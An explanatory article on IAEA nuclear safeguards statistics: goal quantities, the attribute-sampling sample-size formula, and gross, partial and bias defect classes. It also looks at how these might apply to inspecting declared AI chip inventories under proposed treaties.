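# IAEA attribute sampling and defect classes as a template for inspecting AI chips

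## Nuclear safeguards and proposals to inspect AI chips

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. In much of this work, a state declares what material it holds and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with the material itself. Measuring every can and fuel assembly at a large site would take too long, so inspectors use attribute sampling, in which they draw a random sample and classify each item in it as defective or not. Several researchers have proposed something similar for the specialized chips that train and run AI systems. Nobody carries out such inspections under a treaty today, and the proposals include random checks like the IAEA's but leave out most of the statistics behind them. Whether those statistics would suit chips depends first on how similar chip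 inventories are to nuclear ones.

### Declaring and checking nuclear material

The legal basis for safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Each member state without nuclear weapons undertakes to accept safeguards on the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under an agreement it negotiates with the IAEA. According to the agency's glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022), the accounting has three levels. The operator of a facility divides the site into areas, measures the nuclear material that crosses each boundary, takes stock at intervals and keeps the records. A state authority uses these records to prepare reports for the IAEA and arranges access for inspectors. The IAEA then independently checks whether the accounts are correct. In safeguards, a declaration is the operator's or the state's own statement of what exists, where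 it is and what it contains.

The central event in nuclear safeguards is the physical inventory. Between stocktakings, the operator keeps a book inventory, which is the last physical count plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. At the stocktaking, the operator checks what is actually there and lists each item. The state submits its own listing to the IAEA. Inspectors arrive at the same time or soon after, reconcile the two documents, and then check the material itself. They count items, read identification numbers and examine seals. They also weigh containers or measure the radiation coming from them, and sometimes take small samples for chemical analysis. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes an IAEA account that says a large facility can keep up to ten inspectors busy for 7 to 14 days.

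A hypothetical store holds 300 sealed cans of plutonium oxide. The operator's list gives each can's number, shelf and plutonium weight. If inspectors count 300 cans, they know that none is missing, but not that the cans still hold plutonium. To check the contents, they pick numbers at random from the list, ask for those cans and measure them.

Each can is an item, meaning one countable unit on the declared list. At a reactor, the items would be fuel assemblies. Before sampling, inspectors sort the items into strata, which are groups similar enough to sample and measure in the same way, so they can plan one set of measurements for each group. For the IAEA, this means that the items in a stratum have similar physical and chemical characteristics, such as enrichment, container size or composition, and that the operator used a common accounting method to reach their declared values. Fresh fuel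 and spent fuel, for instance, have separate stratum codes.

Nuclear material can be in item form or bulk form. It is in item form when it consists of individually identifiable pieces, such as fuel assemblies or drums. It is in bulk form when it is a liquid, gas or powder, or a large number of small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that nobody identifies individually. An item facility keeps all its material in item form and leaves the items intact while they are there. Most reactors and stores for reactor fuel are item facilities. A bulk handling facility, such as an enrichment or reprocessing plant, works with material in bulk form.

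At an item facility, the book inventory and the physical inventory should agree exactly, and any gap needs investigating. At a bulk plant, some gap is normal because every measurement has an error and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. A diverter there can take material, adjust the records and hope that the loss passes as part of the normal gap. The other way to cheat is to remove material, leave the records unchanged and hope that nobody measures the emptied containers. The IAEA notes that inspectors can detect this only by measuring those containers and comparing the result with the operator's figure. Sampling from an itemized list is a defense against this second method.

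Under the IAEA's definitions, a data center looks much more like an item facility than a bulk plant. This is an inference, since the definitions do not mention chips, but a fairly safe one. Chips come in whole numbers, so the accounts should balance exactly, and the large part of nuclear accountancy that deals with unexplained losses in pipework is of little use. However, the classification depends on whether the chips can be individually identified. The IAEA counts a mass of small units without individual identification as bulk material, and this would include a pallet of chips with no readable serial numbers. Inspectors could count those chips but could not pick a serial number from the list and ask to see the matching chip.

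Sampling also cannot reveal items missing from the declared list, however large the sample. The IAEA's standard agreements concentrated on declared facilities, and by Baker's account they repeatedly failed to expose undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, after which governments greatly strengthened the system. The record at declared facilities looks better. Baker found no case of a state even attempting to divert a significant quantity (roughly, enough material for one nuclear explosive) from a site under these agreements. Safeguards may have deterred states, or states may not have tried for other reasons. As far as the public record shows, the sampling plans have not faced a large real diversion.

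### Accelerators, servers and racks

Here, "accelerator", "AI chip" and "chip" all mean a processor built for AI computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another family. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU often used as a reference point, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory.

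Accelerators sit in servers, computers that also contain ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A common H100 server holds eight accelerators. Servers are mounted in racks, tall cabinets that provide power and cabling. The distinction between server and rack is becoming less clear, since NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 links 72 accelerators across a full rack so that they operate as one machine. An inspector could therefore treat the accelerator, the server or conceivably the rack as the item. Choosing a larger unit shortens the list but lets an operator change more inside each unit without altering the count.

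An agreement on AI would count chips because training a model takes computation, and computation needs hardware that people can find and count. Governments that want to limit dangerous systems would rather limit what the systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before its developer has trained it, so computation serves as a proxy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build a draft treaty on this reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. They argue that AI chips are expensive and specialized, and that the most advanced models require thousands of them. The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for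 the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them.

Their figures show how limiting the number of chips limits the amount of training possible in a given time. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their peak rate, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Reaching 10²⁴ sooner would take more chips. The draft therefore allows groups of chips with up to the capacity of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to stay outside declared facilities, and requires monitoring for anything larger.

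This reasoning weakens as algorithms improve, because the same ability then takes fewer operations and a number of chips that was once safe no longer is. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is one reason their draft also restricts research. Inspectors also can't tell from a count what the chips are computing, which calls for a separate kind of verification. Baker describes verified chip accounts as helpful for certain agreements but not sufficient, and that seems right.

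### Proposals for on-site inspection

Baker's study comes closest to offering a sampling plan. It describes a hypothetical treaty to show that methods with a track record in arms control could verify chip accounts, but does not recommend the treaty as policy. Under the treaty, every cutting-edge AI chip has a unique identifier, and states report each chip's identifier, location and technical specifications to an international body. Inspectors choose a random sample of the identifiers a facility has reported, and the operator gives them access to those chips so they can check that each is present. Baker takes this procedure from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit. Inspectors draw a second random sample to check for tampering. In a third type of inspection, they count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers of some of them to look for chips that the facility has not reported.

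Baker would also require facilities to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Otherwise, an operator who could not produce a chip might say that it had left the day before.

In an appendix on costs, Baker calculates sample sizes by assuming a world with 2.5 billion usable chips, deliberately far more than existed at the time, and a violation that takes between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if it involved 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it involved only 10,000. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories and also verify 25,000 seals, so the burden would be of a similar order to one that states already accept.

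Baker stresses that these figures are rough, and a real plan would need to address two gaps in them. The calculation treats all the world's chips as a single population, whereas the IAEA calculates a sample for each stratum. It also assumes that inspectors will always recognize a defect in the sample. That is reasonable for a missing chip but much less so for an altered one, and the appendix on the tampering check does not specify a test that a chip would fail.

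*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is broader and less detailed. It surveys ten methods, including satellite imagery, customs data and visits to data centers. During a visit, inspectors would catalog chip identifiers and match them to the declared inventory, check that only approved chip models are in use, compare the site's total computing power with an agreed limit, and look for signs of tampering. The survey cites as precedents the IAEA's seals, which carry unique identifiers, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 inspections a year to count and verify specific weapons. It also lists ways to evade an inspection, such as hiding unauthorized hardware.

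The word "cataloging" suggests that inspectors would read every chip's identifier, which is manageable for a few hundred chips but laborious for a hundred thousand. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips at the factories that make them, but they give no sample size for factories or data centers. They also don't say how inspectors should treat a failed match. An identifier that appears on no list might mean that the chip was smuggled, or that a technician replaced a broken part and forgot to record it, and an inspectorate would need a rule for telling the two apart.

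The draft agreement of November 2025 gives the most exact requirements for the declaration. Within 120 days of its entry into force, states would have to bring every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into declared facilities and submit a register listing location, type, quantity, interconnections and "serial or other unique identifiers where available". They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer, which would need approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, so an operator could not explain missing chips by saying they had failed and been scrapped.

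This register resembles the IAEA's itemized list. The words "where available" weaken it, because Baker's procedure starts from an identifier and cannot check a chip that has none. The article on chip consolidation provides for on-site inspections and for "document and inventory verification", but does not specify a sample size or a criterion for a failed check. Scher and colleagues leave much technical detail to annexes that negotiators would still have to write, and they point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left each state to settle the particulars of inspection with the IAEA afterwards.

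The IAEA defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between the declared amount of material and the amount that inspectors measure. Applying this definition requires a quantity to measure and some knowledge of the measurement error. The draft agreement comes closest to supplying such a quantity, since it rates chips by computing capacity in units of one H100. But it uses the rating to set thresholds, not to test whether a particular chip is what its owner declared.

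Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist, and they sketched how to reach it in stages. As of December 2026, governments are discussing guardrails for AI, but no treaty provides for inspectors to count or examine chips. Governments have not agreed on a form for declaring chips, and no international inspectorate has the right to enter data centers and check a declaration.

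## Goal quantity and sample size

Inspectors who check only a sample may miss every defective item, and this is more likely when fewer items are defective. In a store of 200 cans, they would have to measure 180 to have a 90 percent chance of finding a single emptied one, which is nearly as much work as measuring them all. *Statistics applied to safeguards* (1993), a course text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that measuring every can would take time, be expensive and disrupt the plant. The IAEA therefore first decides how much missing material would matter, and calls this amount the goal quantity, M. It then draws a sample large enough to have a good chance of catching a loss of that size, and accepts that it may well miss a smaller one. The assumed violation in Baker's cost estimate for chip inspections served the same purpose as M.

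### Significant quantities

For declared nuclear material, M is normally one significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because this material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. It is 10 tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes each for depleted uranium and thorium. All these figures allow for material lost in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

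People often overlook that the two enriched uranium figures count only the uranium-235. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) gives the example of an Israeli official who said that Iran's 100 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. That stock contained 20 kilograms of uranium-235, which is less than one significant quantity.

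The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the IAEA to timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities", but gives no figures. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's standing advisory group of technical experts spent several years on the question and in 1977 proposed figures for the significant quantity, the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

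Planners must also decide how large a chance of missing M they will accept. This is the non-detection probability, β, and the detection probability is 1 − β. The IAEA's 2001 glossary listed two planning levels for detection probability, 90 percent ("high") and 20 percent ("low"). The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50 percent, so the common values of β are now 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. In an inspection of fresh reactor fuel, for example, inspectors might count the assemblies and then measure enough of them for a 50 percent chance of detecting that someone had removed most of the material from some.

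A state that leaves cans empty for years has to get past more than one inspection. If each inspection has a 20 percent chance of finding a defect and inspectors draw a fresh random sample each time, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of four inspections finds a defect. Safeguards also aim to deter, and some states might not accept even a 20 percent risk of exposure.

### Objections to the figures

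The best-known objection is that the significant quantities are too large. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, and they estimated that about half as much in the same design would still have produced a one-kiloton explosion. Better designs, which the United States had tested by 1951, needed less. Many states under safeguards have advanced nuclear industries, so Cochran and Paine thought the IAEA should assume a skilled bomb-maker. They also criticized the allowance for manufacturing losses, because a state can recover much of the lost material. Because a state could take a little from each of several sites, they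 argued the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one weapon.

In 1994 the IAEA gave two different replies to an earlier version of this report. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high. He said its member states set the figures and preferred not to change them, partly because of the cost. The IAEA was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and he thought a lower threshold could easily double that. The head of safeguards, B. Pellaud, wrote to Cochran and Paine that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the figures and not found enough reason to change them, after weighing the cost of safeguards and the availability of weapons technology as well as the mass of material. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, even one below the significant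 quantity, and that the chance rises gradually with the amount diverted.

Other specialists were divided. The physicist Richard Garwin thought the plutonium figure should be lowered to 4 kilograms at most. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos, thought lowering it would be a mistake because terrorists might not be able to do what expert designers could. Mark's argument has limited relevance to IAEA safeguards, which mainly concern states. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues find Cochran and Paine convincing, at least for some contexts, but still defend the significant quantity as a reference point that governments have agreed on and that does not require judging a particular state's skill.

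The IAEA's figures have not changed. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure. Because the agency is chronically short of money, any such proposal is contentious among its members.

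The critics seem to be right about the physics, and the IAEA's spokesman more or less agreed. The figure has stayed at 8 kilograms because a lower one would cost more and governments would have to agree to it. A clean inspection that met its goal therefore means that inspectors had a stated chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms, and a smaller chance of detecting the loss of 4, which may be enough for a bomb.

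### The sample-size formula

Once planners have chosen M and β, they can calculate how many items to check in each stratum. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the basic formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where D = M/x

- n is the number of items to select, rounded up to a whole number.
- N is the number of items in the stratum.
- β is the accepted probability of missing the diversion.
- M is the goal quantity.
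- x is the average amount of nuclear material in an item, according to the declaration.
- D is the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to falsify to obtain M, also rounded up.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. A diverter would have to empty at least four cans, so D = 8/2 = 4. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 200 × (1 − 0.562) is about 87.5, so the inspectors measure 88 cans.

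The formula comes from the chance that a random sample contains no emptied can at all. This happens only if all four emptied cans are among the 112 that the inspectors leave alone. The first emptied can is in that group with probability 112/200. If it is, 111 places remain among the other 199 cans, so the probability for the second is 111/199, and so on:

112/200 × 111/199 × 110/198 × 109/197 ≈ 0.096

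The inspectors would therefore miss the diversion about 9.6 percent of the time, just inside the 10 percent they had accepted. In general, the probability of drawing no defective item is

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

with one factor for each defective item. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. It applies when people draw items without putting them back, as inspectors do.

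This expression is awkward to solve for n. But when D is small compared with N, the factors are nearly equal, so we can replace each with the first, 1 − n/N. The probability of missing every defect is then roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula. Since the first factor is the largest, the approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so the resulting sample is never too small for the chosen M and β.

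The calculation assumes that a single defect is enough to fail the stratum. The IAEA's older manual on safeguards statistics, IAEA (1982), calls this a zero acceptance plan and explains that it keeps inspection to a minimum. A plan that tolerated one or two defects would need a larger sample for the same protection. If inspectors find a defect, they can calculate a further sample to follow it up.

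### Effect of the goal and the detection probability

The table applies the formula to the same 200 cans, for different numbers of emptied cans and the IAEA's three planning levels.

| Emptied cans (D) | Sample for 20% detection | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |
| 4 | 11 | 32 | 88 |
| 8 | 6 | 17 | 51 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

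With D = 4, raising the detection probability from 50 to 90 percent almost triples the sample, from 32 cans to 88. A 99 percent chance would require 137 cans. To be certain of detection, the inspectors would have to measure 197, leaving only three unmeasured cans, too few to include all four empty ones.

The table also shows that the critics' proposals would require larger samples. If M for plutonium fell to 4 kilograms, D would be 2 and the sample would grow from 88 cans to 137. At Cochran and Paine's 1 kilogram, a diverter would need only half the contents of one can, so D would be 1 and the inspectors would have to measure 180 cans. Each inspection of a store like this one would therefore take longer, whether or not inspections also became more frequent.

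Pellaud's point about gradual detection applies here too. A sample of 88 cans, sized to detect a loss of four, has a 44 percent chance of including the emptied can if there is only one. With two emptied cans, the chance of catching at least one is 69 percent, and with three it is 83 percent. But a single can holds twice as much plutonium as Cochran and Paine consider significant, and this plan would have a 56 percent chance of missing its removal.

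A larger store needs a proportionally larger sample. With 2,000 of these cans and the same goal of 8 kilograms, the formula gives 876, again about 44 percent of the stock. The sample has to grow because the inspectors are looking for a fixed amount of plutonium, and four empty cans are harder to find among 2,000 than among 200. An opinion poll of a thousand people is enough for a small country or a large one because it estimates a percentage.

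Inspectors can sample a smaller fraction of items when a diverter would have to falsify many of them. In an example from the IAEA's 1982 manual, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items of low enriched uranium, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium, and the goal quantity is 1,500 kilograms. A diverter would have to empty 75 items to obtain that much. A sample of 470 items, less than 4 percent of the total, gives inspectors a 95 percent chance (β = 0.05) of finding at least one of the 75.

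### Diversion from several strata

Real facilities have several strata, and a diverter can take items from more than one. The IAEA calculates the sample for each stratum as if all of M were missing from it. A diverter who takes a third of M from each of three strata faces a much lower risk of detection in each, but about the same overall risk as if all of M came from one, because finding one defect anywhere is enough. If a diverter takes a share of M from a stratum, the chance of missing it there is about β raised to the power of that share. The shares add up to 1, so multiplying these chances together gives about β.

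The IAEA's manual demonstrates this with the full fuel plant, which has seven strata and 67,730 items, of which inspectors sample 994. In one diversion strategy, the operator takes 400 kilograms of uranium from the first stratum, 1,000 from the second and 100 from the sixth. Inspectors would miss the loss in the first stratum 45 percent of the time, in the second 14 percent and in the sixth 81 percent. They would miss all three only 4.9 percent of the time, which is within the 5 percent limit. Two other strategies, which spread the loss over five strata, would go undetected 4.4 and 4.3 percent of the time.

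The manual also treats the problem as a game. The diverter chooses which items to falsify to maximize the chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses sample sizes to minimize that maximum. For the 12,000-item stratum, this gives a sample of 479 items, compared with 470 from the ordinary formula, and the two methods agree about as closely for the other strata. This is reassuring because the ordinary formula was not derived for a strategic opponent. The game also yields a rule of thumb for large D: the sample size is roughly the total stock in the stratum divided by M, multiplied by the natural logarithm of 1/β, which is 2.3 for 90 percent detection and 3.0 for 95 percent.

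### Exact sample sizes

Since the formula is an approximation that errs on the large side, inspectors who use it may do some unnecessary work. The 1982 manual offers a closer version:

n = ½(1 − β^(x/M))(2N − M/x + 1)

For the 200 cans this gives 86.9, so the sample is 87. The exact hypergeometric calculation gives the same sample size. Sampling 87 cans leaves a 9.95 percent chance of missing the diversion, while sampling 86 leaves a 10.3 percent chance. The simple formula therefore adds one unnecessary can to the sample.

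Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that for every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample size is either the same as the IAEA's figure or smaller by one, two or three items. The gap may stay this small because, at β = 0.1, the closer formula's correction to the simple formula is less than 1.2 items before rounding, however large the stratum. Krieger and Burr consider the exact calculation only slightly more complicated and see no great obstacle to using it. They recommend it mainly where each sample is expensive, which seems sensible because avoiding three laboratory analyses could be worthwhile, while avoiding three quick radiation readings hardly matters. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* provides tables of exact sample sizes for US nuclear inventories of up to 15,000 items.

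### Items with different amounts of material

The formula uses one average, x, for the whole stratum, which is a more worrying simplification. If some cans hold more plutonium than others, a diverter will prefer the fuller ones and need fewer of them.

The IAEA has long known about this. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, wrote that the assumption of equal weights is generally wrong to some extent. They examined strata in which the weights cluster around a few values, then more general patterns, and derived adjusted sample sizes for a particular diversion strategy. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, modeled the mass of each item as varying randomly around the average. In their model, the operator obtains one significant quantity by completely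 emptying as few items as possible. The number of emptied items, and therefore the sample size needed to catch one, depends on the random masses. Norman and colleagues therefore judged the plans by the expected sample size, as a measure of inspection effort, and the expected probability of selecting a defect, as a measure of effectiveness.

The formula can give too small a sample when the cans hold different amounts. Suppose that 100 of the 200 cans hold 3 kilograms of plutonium and the other 100 hold 1 kilogram. The average is still 2 kilograms, so the formula still gives D = 4 and a sample of 88. But a diverter can now get 9 kilograms from three of the heavier cans. The inspectors would miss all three about 17 percent of the time, above their planned limit of 10 percent.

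Treating the two kinds of can as separate strata solves the problem and, in this case, also saves work. If M/x stays unrounded, as in the 1982 manual, the formula gives a sample of 58 heavy cans and 26 light ones, 84 in total. The chance of a miss is then below 10 percent, whichever combination of whole cans a diverter uses to make up the 8 kilograms. Rounding D up first, as the 2022 glossary prescribes, would reduce the heavy sample to 54, and a diverter who emptied two cans of each kind would then escape detection about 11 percent of the time. The difference is small, but the 2022 version does not always keep the overall chance of a miss below β when the diversion is spread across strata.

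### Selection and recognition

All these figures are selection probabilities, the chance that the sample includes at least one defective item. Like Baker's calculation, the formula assumes that inspectors recognize every defective item they select, so it treats this as the chance of detecting the diversion. An empty can is easy to recognize, but a diverter could instead take 1 kilogram from each of eight cans. The 88-can sample would then include at least one of those cans more than 99 percent of the time, but inspectors would still find nothing if their instrument could not tell a half-full can from a full one. The IAEA therefore warns that the detection probability it achieves may be lower than the planned 1 − β. Where measurement error matters, it divides the sample among methods suited to different sizes of loss.

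## Gross, partial and bias defects

Whether inspectors recognize a defective item in their sample depends on how much material is missing from it and how precisely they can measure what is left. The IAEA therefore plans for gross, partial and bias defects, which differ in how much of the declared material is missing.

### Definitions and examples

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines the three classes in words:

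- A gross defect is an item falsified as far as possible, so that all or most of the declared material is missing. Examples are an emptied plutonium can and a dummy fuel assembly with no nuclear fuel in it.
- A partial defect is an item falsified to such an extent that some fraction of the declared material is still present. An example is a fuel assembly in which the operator has replaced a third of the fuel rods with steel ones.
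- A bias defect is a slightly falsified item, from which only a small fraction of the material is missing. An example is a drum declared to hold 20 kilograms of uranium that actually holds 19.4, a shortfall of 3 percent.

The glossary gives no percentages to separate the classes, and its definitions overlap if read literally. A can with a tenth of its plutonium left is a gross defect because most of the plutonium is missing, but it is also a partial defect because a fraction remains. Even the drum with 97 percent of its uranium fits the wording for a partial defect.

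Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, define the classes numerically by what three instruments for inspecting spent reactor fuel can detect. The coarsest detects a falsified assembly only if all its fuel rods, or pins, are missing. The intermediate one requires at least 30 percent to be missing, and the finest requires 0.38 percent, which is less than one pin in an assembly of 250. For an assembly with 96 pins, removing all of them is therefore a gross defect, removing 29 to 95 is a partial defect, and removing 1 to 28 is a bias defect.

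Under this scheme, an assembly that has lost 28 of its 96 pins, or 29 percent, has only a bias defect, though few people would call that a small fraction. The IAEA's glossary lists the finest of the three instruments as a partial defect test that can detect the removal of a single pin. The IAEA therefore apparently counts one missing pin as a partial defect, while Krieger and colleagues count it as a bias defect.

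The confusion arises because the classes describe the instruments as much as the items. The IAEA's 1982 manual on safeguards statistics makes this clearer. It distinguishes large, medium and small defects, and defines a medium defect as one that a quick test would miss but a more precise measurement of the same item would reveal. If the quick test is tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right, the manual suggests inspectors would notice when more than half the contents were gone. For an instrument with a 5 percent measurement error, it sets the detection limit at four times the error, or 20 percent. A container that is 30 percent short therefore has a medium defect if the inspectors tip it and a large one if they use the instrument.

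A defect's class also depends on what the inspectors count as an item. In *Independent Verification of a Material Balance at a LEU Fuel Fabrication Plant*, Sorenson, McSweeney and colleagues (1977) planned an inspection of a plant with about 50,000 fuel rods in some 800 assemblies. They advised inspecting individual rods to detect dummy rods, and assemblies to detect whether whole assemblies were missing. Each assembly held about 62 rods, so a single dummy rod is a gross defect if the item is the rod, but removes less than 2 percent of the material if the item is the assembly.

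### Comparing two measurements

To find anything less obvious than an empty can, inspectors compare their own measurement with the operator's declared value. The result is the operator–inspector difference, which the IAEA usually expresses as a fraction of the declared value:

d = (operator's value − inspector's value) / operator's value

If the operator declares 2.00 kilograms of plutonium and the inspector measures 1.80, d is 10 percent. That could mean someone took 200 grams, or just that one of the measurements was off.

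Measurement errors can be random or systematic. Random error varies unpredictably, up or down, between measurements of the same can, so averaging repeated readings reduces it. It is usually expressed as a standard deviation. When errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value. If an instrument has a random error of 5 percent, averaging four readings reduces the error to 2.5 percent.

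Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements. A scale that reads 2 percent high will do so for every can, and weighing the cans again will not reduce the error. Inspectors can estimate the error by measuring a standard whose content they know, and then correct for it, but some error always remains because the estimate is imperfect. The IAEA calls an intermediate kind short-term systematic error. For example, if a laboratory recalibrates its equipment between inspections, all the measurements from one inspection may share an error that differs from the next inspection's.

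The operator and the inspector both make measurement errors, so the uncertainty in d combines the two. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. With standard deviations of 2 percent for the operator and 5 percent for the inspector, it is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 percent. The inspector's error is usually larger because operators often analyze samples in a laboratory, while inspectors often rely on portable radiation detectors.

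Inspectors then need an alarm threshold, the value of d above which they treat an item as defective. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations* (Burr, 2016) uses three standard deviations of d, while the 1982 manual uses four. In one of the manual's examples, an instrument measures the enrichment of uranium powder with a 2.5 percent error, so the threshold is 10 percent. Inspectors therefore treat a container declared at 3.25 percent enrichment as defective if the reading differs from that value by more than 0.325 percentage points.

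To set the threshold, inspectors must know how large the errors usually are, and they estimate this from differences in earlier inspections. Burr's simulations suggest that two earlier inspections with two measured items each are too few for a useful estimate.

A difference above the threshold calls for an investigation, but it does not prove diversion. In another example from the 1982 manual, inspectors at a uranium fuel plant check a sample of items and find 16 mistakes in the operator's calculations, only some of which favor a diverter. Scaled up to the whole plant, the mistakes have a net effect of 212 kilograms in the diverter's favor, plus or minus 368 kilograms. The manual concludes that there is no reason to think the net effect differs from zero, and even the worst end of the range is well below the goal quantity of 1,500 kilograms.

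### The chance of recognizing a shortfall

The identification probability is the chance that a measurement recognizes a defective item as defective. To calculate it, suppose that a fraction s of the declared material is missing, that the combined error in d has a standard deviation δ, and that the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or 3δ. Without any error, d would equal s. With normally distributed error, d varies around s, and the inspectors recognize the defect when it comes out above 3δ. The missing fraction lies s/δ standard deviations above zero, so the probability is

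p = Φ(s/δ − 3)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. This treats δ as a fixed percentage of the declared amount and assumes that systematic errors average out to zero.

With an error of 5 percent, the threshold is 15 percent. A 10 percent shortfall is two standard deviations, so p = Φ(2 − 3) = Φ(−1), or about 16 percent. For a 3 percent shortfall, p = Φ(0.6 − 3) = Φ(−2.4), or about 0.8 percent. With an error of 0.5 percent, the threshold drops to 1.5 percent, and the same 3 percent shortfall gives p = Φ(6 − 3) = Φ(3), or more than 99 percent.

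| Share of material missing | Recognized with 5% error | Recognized with 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 15% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

A shortfall equal to the threshold has an even chance of setting off the alarm, because the error is equally likely to raise or lower d. Inspectors can be nearly sure of recognizing a defect only when the shortfall is at least about six standard deviations, which is 30 percent for the coarser instrument and 3 percent for the finer one.

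Lowering the threshold would catch more defects but also cause more false alarms. At three standard deviations, a can with nothing missing sets off the alarm about 0.13 percent of the time. The plan in the previous section required 88 cans from a store of 200. If nothing is missing from any of them and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11 percent. At two standard deviations, inspectors would recognize a 10 percent shortfall half the time instead of 16 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 87 percent. Each alarm means an investigation and perhaps an accusation, which makes the higher threshold understandable.

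Instruments are often less precise in the field than under good conditions. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues discuss a method that determines uranium enrichment from gamma rays. Its random error can be below 0.5 percent under good conditions. Comparisons of operators' and inspectors' figures for the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide gave 2 to 4 percent, and total errors for some items were between 4 and 20 percent. With a 20 percent error, the alarm threshold would be 60 percent, and inspectors would recognize a half-empty container only 31 percent of the time.

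An instrument's identification probability does not always follow the smooth curve of the normal distribution. Based on field trials, Krieger and colleagues assumed that each of their three instruments identifies every defect at or above its limit and none below it. They also excluded dummy pins made of material that gives a signal similar to that of spent fuel. An identification probability holds only for the kind of falsification that the inspectors considered when calculating it.

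### Taking less from more items

A diverter who takes only a little from each item makes each defect harder to recognize, but has to falsify more items to collect the same total, so inspectors are more likely to pick one.

Krieger and colleagues considered assemblies that each contain 96 pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. To obtain 8 kilograms, a diverter could take all the pins from 4 assemblies, 48 pins from each of 8, 28 from each of 14, or one from each of 384. Because their instruments have sharp limits, only three choices are worth considering. The diverter can take all the pins from each assembly, take 95 and stay below the limit of the coarsest instrument, or take 28 and stay below the limit of the intermediate one. Taking fewer than 28 would create more defective assemblies without making any of them harder to recognize.

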